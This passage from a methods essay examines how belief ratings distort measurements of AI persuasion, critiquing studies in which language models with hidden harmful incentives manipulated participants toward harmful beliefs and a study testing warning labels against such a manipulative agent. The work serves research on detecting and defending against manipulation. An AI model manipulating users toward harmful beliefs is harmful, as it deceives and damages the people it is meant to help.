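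The average absolute change is zero only if everyone gives the same answer twice. When changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, it is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. On the slider from the earlier examples, ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and the two ratings correlate at 0.8. The changes then have a standard deviation of 15.8, so the average absolute change is 12.6 points even without persuasion. With a correlation of 0.94, as in the control group of the spoken-conversation experiment, it would still be 6.9 points.

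Shen and colleagues also report a standardised effect of 0.148. If this is the average signed change divided by its standard deviation of 22.4, the net movement was only about 3.3 points. That net figure doesn't measure the manipulation either, because harmful and beneficial incentives may have pushed people in opposite directions.

Comparing conditions is more informative, because people were randomly assigned to a version of the model. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive. This is good evidence that the incentive influenced people, but it doesn't show that the influence was 15.7 points.

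Reactivity probably lowers the 15.7 average, because anyone who remembers their first answer and repeats it counts as zero change. Shen and colleagues used distractor questions to limit priming, but put them at the start of the study. The first belief rating came directly before the conversation, so it was still fresh in participants' minds. Polarisation could raise the average, because shifts towards opposite ends of the scale add up instead of cancelling. The ordinary variation in people's answers from one rating to the next probably matters more than either effect, and it makes the average overstate influence.

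Unsteady answers also affect the study's results on detecting manipulation. Shen and colleagues tested whether existing automated methods for spotting manipulative language predict how much people's beliefs change, and nearly all the correlations were close to zero. They measured absolute change, meaning its size regardless of direction. If much of that change is noise, even a perfect detector would correlate weakly with it.

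Their more encouraging result has the opposite problem. Four language models predicted the signed change in belief from the conversations and each person's first rating, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. The first rating alone predicts some of the change because of regression to the mean. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8 and have equal variance, a prediction based only on the first rating would correlate with the change at about 0.32.

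### A percentage made from two shifts

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) adapted a harmful agent from that study to test a warning system. They had 488 people in the United States ask for advice from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which tried to steer them towards a harmful belief. They randomly assigned people to talk with the same agent either with or without warnings. After the model's third reply, the warned group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labels marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Both groups rated the belief once before the conversation and once after.

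Agreement with the harmful belief rose by 15.3 points without warnings and by 3.3 points with them. These happen to be close to the two figures from Shen and colleagues, but here 15.3 is a signed change in one group. Smith and colleagues had chosen the eight statements that produced the largest shifts in the earlier study, so a large change isn't surprising.

The 12-point difference is a proper treatment effect because both groups answered the same belief questions. But Smith and colleagues lead with the claim that warnings reduced the shift by 78%. That percentage treats the whole 15.3-point shift as the model's influence, and the study had no neutral conversation to show how far ratings would have risen anyway.

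There is good reason to expect some background rise, because participants first rated all eight statements and the software then offered them topics from among those they had rated lowest for belief and confidence. Regression to the mean would raise those ratings. If the rise was 2 points, the model moved people 13.3 points without warnings and 1.3 points with them, a reduction of 90%. If it was 4 points, the reduction was 106%, meaning warned participants moved slightly away from the harmful belief. The difference between the groups is 12 points whatever the background rise.

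Participants' confidence in their belief rose by about 11 points in both groups, but the same selection makes this rise hard to interpret. The software had steered people towards topics they felt unsure about, so regression to the mean would raise their confidence. Discussing a subject may also make people surer of their opinion, and so may rating it twice, since Holland and colleagues found that repetition increased certainty.

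Reactivity could have pushed the 12-point difference either way. A wish to be consistent shrinks large shifts more than small ones, so it should have narrowed the difference. Warnings could have widened it. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them, and then see the same slider again, know that a careful person wouldn't have moved it far, so they may put it back near their first answer whatever they now believe. The second effect seems likely to be stronger, so the 12-point difference is perhaps too large, but nobody has measured either effect in this setting.

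There is some evidence that the first rating didn't create the difference. Participants were asked only after the conversation whether they planned to act on at least some of the advice, and the warned group scored 0.52 standard deviations lower, similar to the standardised difference of 0.50 in belief shift. But embarrassment could have influenced both answers, since few people want to say they will follow advice from a manipulative chatbot.

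### A rating after every message

Moore and colleagues asked most often. They told participants to expect a question after each message from GPT-5, which sent messages of up to 300 characters. A standard conversation had four messages, so each person gave six ratings in a session that typically lasted about nine minutes.

All five groups listed in the appendix gave ratings during the conversation. The nine control participants might have discussed cats and dogs while repeatedly rating whether social media are making people stupid. The study therefore can't show what effect the repeated ratings had. Even if one group had skipped them, the comparison would have been weak because participants weren't randomly assigned to groups.

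Participants who chose a decision from their own lives had conversations of 2 to 10 messages. Longer conversations included more ratings as well as more arguments, so either could explain a difference between long and short conversations.

Moore and colleagues took 84 people who had discussed whether social media are making people stupid and sorted them into two clusters by the path their ratings followed. In one cluster, 44 people ended only about 4 points further in the model's direction than they began. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back, ending about 44 points further in the model's direction. All 84 also rated several related beliefs before and after the conversation, so they answered even more questions than the standard schedule requires.

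The participants in the two clusters may form a continuum rather than two kinds of people. The sorting method, *k*-means, returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, which here was two. Moore and colleagues note that the total amount of movement largely drives the split.

Ruth could have drifted back because she really reconsidered. The model's best argument may have come in an early message, and by the third message she may have thought of objections or noticed that the model was repeating itself. She would then have drifted back even if nobody had shown her a slider, and the repeated ratings would have revealed a change that a pre-post study misses.

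Anchoring could also make ratings fall back, but only if people compare themselves with their original answer, notice how far they have moved, and retreat towards it. If each answer instead leans towards the one just before it, as in the earlier example with Ruth, the ratings lag behind her belief but keep rising as long as the belief does.

Regression to the mean could explain part of the early movement, since the model always argued against the first answer. People who started with higher ratings were more likely to be in the cluster that moved a lot, although they also had more room to move down. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the return, because someone whose early rating overshot by chance would be more likely to end up in that cluster, and their next rating would tend to come back. But noise can't explain most of the movement. On a slider with a standard deviation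 of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between ratings, the half of people who happened to move most in a given direction would shift by about 13 points on average, far less than 44.

Researchers could separate these explanations with better comparison groups. If the jumps and returns were noise, they should also appear in a neutral control group, which would need to be much larger than nine people. People who rated the statement only at the end would have no original answer to return to. If anchoring caused the drift, they should finish further in the model's direction than people who answered throughout. If reconsideration caused it, the two groups should finish in about the same place.

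It is also unclear why 44 people barely changed their ratings. The arguments may have been weak, or the frequent ratings may have kept people from changing their minds, as frequent verdicts seem to have done in Yearsley and Pothos's experiment about a murder case. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions "may encourage participants to stabilize responses".

Averaged over the two clusters, the 84 people moved about 23 points in the model's direction. This is a before-after change, so regression to the mean has probably made it too high. Reactivity more likely made it too low, because people gave a first answer and then kept restating a position while the model argued against that answer. We can't tell which error is larger.

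The error could spread to other research, because Moore and colleagues also use the human ratings to check simulated people on whom developers could test persuasive models. Another language model judged the conversations and ratings together for human likeness. It gave the best simulation 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for a language model simply playing a person. If frequent questions make people change their minds more slowly, simulated people who match these participants well will also change their minds too slowly, and a developer who relies on them will underestimate a model's influence on people who aren't being questioned.

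### The designs side by side

The last column of the table gives the inferred effect of reactivity on each reported result, leaving aside the other biases.

| Study | When people rate the belief | Comparison group | Reported result | Other bias that remains | Likely effect of reactivity (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Before and after | No persuasive conversation | 9.4-point difference in final opinion | Little | Lowers it |
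| Akbulut and colleagues | Before and after | One-sided cards | Odds ratios of 1.83 and 2.10 for flipped policy beliefs | Accidental flips and persuasive cards lower them | Lowers them |
| Shen and colleagues | Before and after | No hidden incentive, but included in the average | 15.7-point average absolute change | Unsteady answers raise it | Probably lowers it |
| Smith and colleagues | Before and after | Same manipulative model without warnings | 12-point difference, or 78% less shift | Selecting low first ratings distorts the percentage | Unclear, perhaps raises the difference |
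| Moore and colleagues | Before, after every message, and at the end | Unrelated conversation, nine people | About 23 points of before-after change in one group of 84 | Regression to the mean raises it | Lowers it |

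## Designs that reduce the problem, and what they cost

Moore and colleagues asked for a rating after every message to see when beliefs moved. Researchers can find that out, at least for the average participant, without asking anyone more than once.

### One question at a random point

Suppose a conversation includes five messages from the model. Before it starts, a computer randomly assigns each participant a number from one to five. A participant assigned three reads and answers three messages, then sees the slider for the first time and sets it. The other groups do the same after one, two, four or five messages. The five groups' averages, plotted in order, show how the typical rating changes during the conversation, and a neutral group on the same schedule provides a comparison at each point.

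Participants in this design have no earlier number to stay close to, and they don't practise an opinion by reporting it repeatedly. As in a post-only study, Ruth's one answer may still misreport what she thinks. Participants who expect a question after each message, as Moore and colleagues' did, may also keep an answer ready from the start, so it is safer to tell them only that the study includes some questions about opinions.

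Asking each person at only one randomly chosen checkpoint requires many more participants than asking everyone at every checkpoint. On a slider where ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 156 ratings has a standard error of about 2 points (25/√156). Five checkpoints in two groups make ten averages, so the study needs about 1,560 people. If everyone answered at every checkpoint, the same 156 people could supply all five averages for their group, so 312 people would be enough for both groups.

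The difference is even larger for small steps, such as how much the AI's effect grew between the third and fourth messages. When the same people answer both times, much of the noise cancels, because someone who likes the tax gives it a high rating each time. If their two ratings correlate at 0.8, 312 people can measure that growth with a standard error of 1.8 points. The 1,560 people who each answered once would measure it with a standard error of 4 points, and it would take about 7,800 people to reduce that to 1.8. Random checkpoints can show whether most of the influence comes early or late, but rarely whether one particular message had an effect. Researchers who only want to compare early with late can use two checkpoints and about 625 people.

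Collecting only one rating per person can't show how each person's belief changes during the conversation. With this design, Moore and colleagues would have seen only the average of their two clusters. They might have suspected a split if the ratings spread out as the conversation went on, but they couldn't have told whether the people whose ratings jumped early were the ones whose ratings drifted back.

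Conversations that end early can also distort the curve. If half the participants are still at 40 after two messages and leave, while the other half have moved to 60 and continue, the average after the second message is 50. After the fourth, only the second group is left to ask, so the average rises to 60 although nobody changed their mind in between.

To avoid this, researchers should randomly assign each person a checkpoint before the conversation starts. They should question anyone who leaves early as they leave, and count the answer at that person's assigned checkpoint. The curve then shows the effect of offering people up to four messages, which is smaller than the effect of four messages on someone who reads them all. Some people will close the window without answering, and they remain a problem. Fixing the number of messages makes early exits easier to spot but the conversation less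 natural.

### Randomizing the schedule

Random checkpoints sidestep reactivity without revealing how large it is. To measure it, researchers have to let chance decide which schedule each person gets, as in Solomon's four-group design. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the difference between the two treatment effects has a standard error of

√(4 × 25²/*n*) = 50/√*n*

For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If asking changes a 10-point effect by 2 points, then

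*n* = (2.8 × 50/2)² = 4,900

That is 4,900 people in each of four groups, or 19,600 altogether. Detecting the 10-point effect itself takes only about 98 people in each of two groups. Adjusting for the first rating, where there is one, would bring the 4,900 down to about 3,300 if the two ratings correlate at 0.8. (The earlier figure of 21,000 people in total already included this adjustment but was for a smaller distortion, 1.6 points.)

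Few research teams can afford that for a question about method. One cheaper version tests only the effect of the questions asked during the conversation, by comparing turn-by-turn elicitation with a pre-post design. Everyone gives an opening rating, so researchers can adjust for it in all four groups, and about 1,800 people per group would be enough to detect a 2-point difference. This design can't measure the effect of the opening question, but direct evidence is most limited for the questions asked during the conversation.

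A large study could also omit the opening question for a random tenth of its participants. With 10,000 people split evenly between a persuasive and a neutral conversation, this design would have an 80% chance of detecting a distortion of about 4.5 points. It would miss the 2-point distortion in the example, but combining ten such studies might reveal it if they used similar questions and conversations.

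### Bias against noise

Without that evidence, researchers have to choose between a noisy estimate and one that may be too small. They can reasonably choose whichever is likely to be closer to the true value. Statisticians often measure this closeness by the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. It equals the variance plus the squared bias.

Let the true effect be 10 points and let each group have *n* people. The post-only estimate has a variance of 2 × 25²/*n*, or 1,250/*n*, and no bias from an opening question. For the pre-post design, take round figures from Jordan and colleagues: asking twice shrinks the effect by 20%, here 2 points, and halves the standard error, which divides the variance by four. The two designs do equally well when

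1,250/*n* = 312.5/*n* + 2²

*n* = 937.5/4 ≈ 234

The post-only design has the lower expected error when each group has more than about 235 people. The table gives the root mean squared error in slider points.

| People per group | Typical error, post-only | Typical error, pre-post |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 235 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

However large the sample, the pre-post error stays at 2 points or more, because extra people remove noise and leave the bias alone.

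The break-even point of 235 people per group depends on the 20% estimate, which comes from survey experiments, not AI conversations. It would be about 710 at the low end of Jordan and colleagues' confidence interval (11.5%) and about 115 at the high end (28.5%). If an opening question doesn't distort a ten-minute conversation at all, asking twice is better at any sample size. If it enlarges the effect by 2 points, as McDonald and Hanmer's "opportunity to revise" hypothesis would allow, the break-even point is again 235, because the calculation squares the bias and so its direction doesn't matter.

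Asking twice compares better with asking once when the effect is smaller. A 20% loss from a 5-point effect is 1 point, which moves the break-even point to about 940 people per group. Jordan and colleagues simulated an effect of this size, 0.2 standard deviations. With about 200 people per group, the average error was 0.079 standard deviations for the post-only estimate and 0.052 for the repeated one. With about 800 per group, the errors were almost equal, at 0.040 and 0.041. This near-tie comes slightly before 940 because they averaged absolute errors, while the 940 figure is based on squared errors, which give more weight to the occasional large errors of a noisy design.

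In the smaller of these simulated samples, the repeated design detected the effect 89% of the time, compared with 52% for the post-only design. A small pilot should therefore ask twice, even if doing so shrinks the measured effect by a fifth.

Asking twice and dividing the result by 0.8 would be the best option if the 20% reduction were certain. It isn't, so researchers could report a range beside the uncorrected figure, such as the 10.6 to 13.1 points calculated earlier for a measured effect of 9.4.

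### Asking earlier, or asking something else

Researchers who skip the opening question can recover some precision by adjusting for other facts about participants, but only if those facts predict the final rating. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) cites a study in which commercial scores and administrative data predicted almost none of the variation in people's stated presidential vote. Adjusting for such data would reduce the sample a study needs by 0.5%.

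An earlier answer to the same question predicts a person's later answer much better, and researchers can collect it in a separate survey beforehand. Broockman and colleagues describe such a design for testing door-to-door canvassing. Researchers invite registered voters by post to an online survey with several questions on one issue, and average each person's answers into an index. Later, canvassers visit the people who answered and talk to them about either that issue or an unrelated one. The visit appears to have nothing to do with the survey. Researchers then measure the effect with a follow-up survey by email.

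Broockman and colleagues estimate that a study using all of these practices could cost about $20,000, compared with more than $1 million for one using none. Most of that saving comes from not knocking on the doors of people who never answer surveys, so it won't carry over to online AI studies. But those studies could still present the survey and the chatbot conversation as unrelated. For example, Ruth might answer twenty questions about politics on Monday, including one about air fares, and on Friday accept an invitation from a differently titled study to talk with a chatbot. She would be less likely to remember her answer of 40 or to guess that anyone will compare it with a second answer.

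Some people who answer on Monday won't come back. If a fifth of them drop out, researchers pay for 125 first surveys to get 100 conversations, although the groups stay comparable if researchers wait until Friday to assign people at random. Opinions also drift between the surveys. If two ratings ten minutes apart correlate at 0.8, ratings several days apart might correlate at 0.7. A study that would need 1,000 people without a first rating would then need 510 with the longer gap, compared with 360 with the shorter one. Combining several questions into an index raises the correlation, because careless answers to single questions partly cancel out. An ethics committee may also question hiding the link between the surveys from participants.

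Nobody has shown that waiting days between surveys removes the distortion. In Broockman and colleagues' design, everyone who might receive the treatment answers the first survey, so the design can't measure what that survey changed. Perini and colleagues found that people became less consistent after a 30-minute wait if they couldn't see their earlier answers, which suggests that the influence of remembered answers fades fairly quickly. But in the Philippines, surveyed households were still more likely than unsurveyed ones to take up insurance months later. A gap probably reduces the influence of a remembered number more than it reduces any interest in the subject that the first survey created.

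Researchers can also ask related questions before the conversation instead of the identical one. Ruth might say what she thinks of fuel duty and airport expansion, then see the air fare question for the first time at the end. She would have no earlier rating to repeat, but her answers would still help to predict her final rating. If they correlate with it at 0.5, the study needs 25% fewer people than it would with no earlier answers. With an identical question that correlates at 0.8, it needs 64% fewer.

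The related questions have to be asked before the conversation, not after it. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions usually go together. If researchers asked about fuel duty instead of air fares after the conversation, they might miss a real change of mind about air fares. Related questions could also draw attention to the subject before the treatment does, a risk that Christiani and colleagues raise.

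Filler questions are the most common precaution and have the least support. Jordan and colleagues found that filler did not reduce the loss in their short surveys, although they still suggest including some where there is room. Filler seems to do little harm. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) reports this result from five surveys with 15,159 people. But ten extra questions still add minutes that researchers have to pay for.

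Hiding the earlier answer has no drawback, but Ruth will probably still remember her answer of 40 during a ten-minute conversation.

### Watching instead of asking

If asking people their beliefs distorts the results, researchers could record what people do instead. They can offer a petition or a chance to donate straight after the conversation, with no ratings before or after it. A decision to sign then can't be influenced by a rating the person has just given. If the study also needs a rating, researchers can offer the petition first to a random half of participants and ask the other half for the rating first, so that each outcome is measured first in half the sample.

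However, the petition experiments suggested that behaviour is a poor substitute for a belief rating. Someone may accept every argument for the air fare tax but never sign petitions.

Researchers can also look for changes of belief in the conversation itself. Ruth types four replies, and a reader could judge from each whether she is being persuaded. Researchers now often use a language model to do this, which works well when people announce their decision. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) used GPT-4 to label whether the persuader had succeeded in artificial dialogues, and checked 50 of them by hand. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.33 when GPT-4 and a person labelled the persuader's rhetorical strategy in real conversations.

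Jaipersaud and colleagues also tested a method that needs less computation and estimates at every turn whether the listener has been persuaded. As a language model processes a dialogue, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, here the probability that the listener has been persuaded. The researchers trained the probe on activations from a small model, Llama-3.2-3b, using roughly 100 artificial dialogues with a persuaded listener and 100 without.

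They then applied it to conversations in which one person asked another to donate to a charity. After each turn, they measured how well the probe separated people who decided to donate from people who did not. The probe did best around the middle of these conversations, which averaged 20 turns, because people usually said then what they would do. In dialogues between two AI agents, it did best near the end, when the listening agent tended to announce its decision.

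This pattern shows the method's limits for studying belief. The probe finds the point where the decision becomes detectable in the text, which may come well after the person's mind has changed, or never if the person says little. Politeness can also register as agreement. In one failed appeal, the probe's estimate dropped sharply when the listener refused, then rose again over the last two turns as the pair wished each other a nice day. The estimate from a related probe for agreeableness fell when a listener asked a clarifying question. Ruth's objection about relatives abroad might therefore look like resistance when she is thinking the tax through, and a polite "good point" might look like persuasion.

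The experiment also used a choice about donating as its outcome, so it can't show that a probe tracks a change in belief such as a move from 40 to 55 on a slider. Both sets of test conversations contained mostly successful persuasion, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had another model generate extra examples of failed persuasion to balance them. A larger model might infer opinions from conversations more accurately, but it can't recover an opinion the person doesn't reveal.

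To show that a probe measures belief, researchers would have to compare it with ratings, which reintroduces reactivity. They could avoid this by asking each person for a single rating at a random point in the conversation. Together, these ratings would cover every stage, and no one would have given an earlier one. Researchers could train a probe on these people's transcripts and apply it to conversations without ratings. They could also check whether people who gave an opening rating show fewer signs of agreement in their messages than people who didn't.

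### Asking people to imagine not having had the conversation

The most direct way to avoid an opening question is to ask Ruth afterwards whether the model changed her mind, but people are bad at answering this. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) tested the question with facts about little-known politicians and policies. In one experiment, 87% of Democrats said a harassment accusation made them less likely to support a Republican state legislator, while most Republicans said it made no difference. The experiment also randomly varied who read about the accusation. Democrats who read about it supported the legislator about as much as Democrats who hadn't, while support among Republicans who read about it was 2 points lower on a seven-point scale.

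Graham and Coppock argue that people use the question to express their present opinion. The Democrats were saying that they didn't support him, which had been true all along. When people could state their opinion first, the share who claimed any change fell by 10 percentage points, so some of the bias comes from this. A study that simply asks users whether a chatbot changed their minds will probably pick up a good deal of what they already thought.

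Graham and Coppock propose a "counterfactual format" instead. Ruth rates the tax after the conversation, then rates it again as she thinks she would have if the conversation had never happened. The difference is her own estimate of the model's influence. She gives both answers after hearing the arguments, so neither can change how she took them in. Researchers get an estimate for each person by asking only one extra question.

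Graham and Coppock (2021) compared answers to the direct question about change and to the counterfactual format with randomized experiments for ten pieces of information, separately for Democrats and Republicans. Answers to the direct question pointed in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of the 20 comparisons, and answers to the counterfactual format did so in three. The original article said that neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one was distinguishable from zero in any of those three. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* corrects this to two. The third is the accusation against the state legislator, which Democrats wrongly believed had lowered their support for him by half a point. Republicans thought it had lowered their support by about 1 point, roughly half the true drop.

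In six of the 20 comparisons, the counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experimental one. Graham and Coppock therefore treat it as a measure of how much people think their minds changed. In AI studies, people's answers could be badly wrong, because they may not notice manipulation or may not like to admit that a chatbot persuaded them. The counterfactual question can't replace a control group, but it is worth adding to a post-only study, after the main rating, because it shows how much influence people are aware of.

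### Giving each person two conversations

Researchers can also gain precision with a within-subject design, in which each person has both conversations in random order. Unlike a pre-post study, this design is an ordinary post-only experiment until the second conversation starts, so researchers can always fall back on the answers people gave after the first.

The difficulty is carryover, the influence of the first conversation on the second answer. In a hypothetical example, a persuasive conversation raises support by 10 points, and 7 of those points remain after a later chat about pets.

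| Order of conversations | Rating after the first | Rating after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive, then neutral | 60 | 57 |
| Neutral, then persuasive | 50 | 60 |

The first answers give the correct effect, 60 − 50 = 10. The second answers give 60 − 57 = 3. Averaging the two, which statisticians call pooling, gives 6.5.

Liu and Zhang work out what pooling estimates in general. Write *τ* for the true average effect and *δ* for the carryover gap, which is the average carryover from the neutral conversation minus the average carryover from the persuasive one. Then

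pooled estimate = *τ* + *δ*/2

Here *δ* is 0 − 7 = −7, so the pooled estimate is 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. Pooling gives the right answer only if *δ* is zero, which can happen even when there is carryover. If both conversations raised answers to the second question by 3 points, the two carryover effects would cancel.

This design is therefore a bad choice for a persuasive conversation followed by a neutral one, because researchers expect the influence of the first to last. It makes more sense for comparing two models on two unrelated issues. Ruth might discuss air fares with one model and fish farm licences with the other, with the pairing and order randomised. She could still start the second conversation tired, or wary because the first model was pushy.

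Researchers often check for carryover by testing whether the estimated effect differs between the first and second answers, and pool the data if the difference isn't significant. Liu and Zhang show that this approach fails because the test is too insensitive. In an experiment by Clifford and colleagues on support for welfare spending, researchers could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.20 points on a three-point scale using the first answers alone, but the test could reliably detect only carryover gaps of at least 0.34 points. When Liu and Zhang artificially lowered one group's second answers by 0.20 points, the test still did not find a significant difference.

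Using the test to choose the analysis also makes the result look more certain than it is. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. In calculations based on the same experiment, the intervals researchers would report after this procedure contained it 92% of the time with no carryover gap, but only 43% of the time with a gap of about 0.19 points. Larger samples don't help researchers who always pool, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

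Liu and Zhang recommend asking how large the gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If *t* is the pooled estimate divided by its standard error, the smallest gap that would make a significant result non-significant, as a multiple of the pooled estimate, is

2 × (1 − 1.96/|*t*|)

For a pooled effect of 8 points with a standard error of 1.33, *t* is 6 and the multiple is 1.35. The gap would have to be about 10.8 points, in the same direction as the effect, to make the result non-significant. Liu and Zhang could estimate gaps for eight published papers. The absolute size of these gaps averaged 0.35 times the pooled effect, compared with the average of 1.17 times needed to make the results non-significant.

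This is reassuring about whether an effect exists but gives little information about its size, which a developer with a threshold needs to know. The same equation can give a range for the size if we subtract half of each plausible gap from the pooled estimate. If the gap could lie anywhere between −4 and 2 points, a pooled estimate of 8 means a true effect between 7 and 10. A developer whose threshold is 10 would then know that a gap of −4 would put the true effect at the threshold, and could consider whether a gap of that size is likely.

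Liu and Zhang think equal carryover is easier to defend in a pre-post study, where everyone has the same experience before the treatment. But the losses in Jordan and colleagues' pre-post experiments suggest that carryover isn't always equal in such studies. The sensitivity calculation also works for these studies if researchers subtract the whole interaction, *R*(1) − *R*(0), instead of half the gap. A measured effect of 8 would reach a threshold of 10 if the opening question had reduced it by 2 points.

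### Matching the design to the purpose

The figures below assume a standard deviation of 25 points and, for the pre-post design, a 20% loss and a halved standard error.

| Purpose | Design | Approximate size | What researchers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline effect, for comparison with a threshold | Post-only, with a neutral control group | 1,250 people per group for a standard error of 1 point | Separate results for initial supporters and opponents |
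| Ranking of models | Pre-post, on the same schedule for every model | 960 people per model to detect a true difference of 2 points | The exact size of each effect |
| Timing of change | Random checkpoints | 1,560 people for five checkpoints in two groups | Individual paths |

When a study is meant to estimate an overall effect, surveying people several days beforehand can again let researchers break the results down by starting opinion, though the first survey may still influence later answers. A team that can recruit only 100 people per group should ask people their beliefs both before and after, and report how much larger the effect would be if asking beforehand had reduced it by a plausible amount.

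For ranking models, the post-only design would need about 2,450 people per model to detect the same 2-point difference, so asking twice saves a good deal of money even after the loss. If the models argue in very different ways, the loss could differ between them, so it is worth letting some randomly chosen participants in each model's group skip the opening question.

Researchers who need to see when each person's beliefs change can add a smaller group, randomly assigned from the same pool, that answers after every message. If this group's beliefs move much less by the end than those of people who answered only at the last checkpoint, its answers probably understate how far people move when they aren't asked repeatedly.
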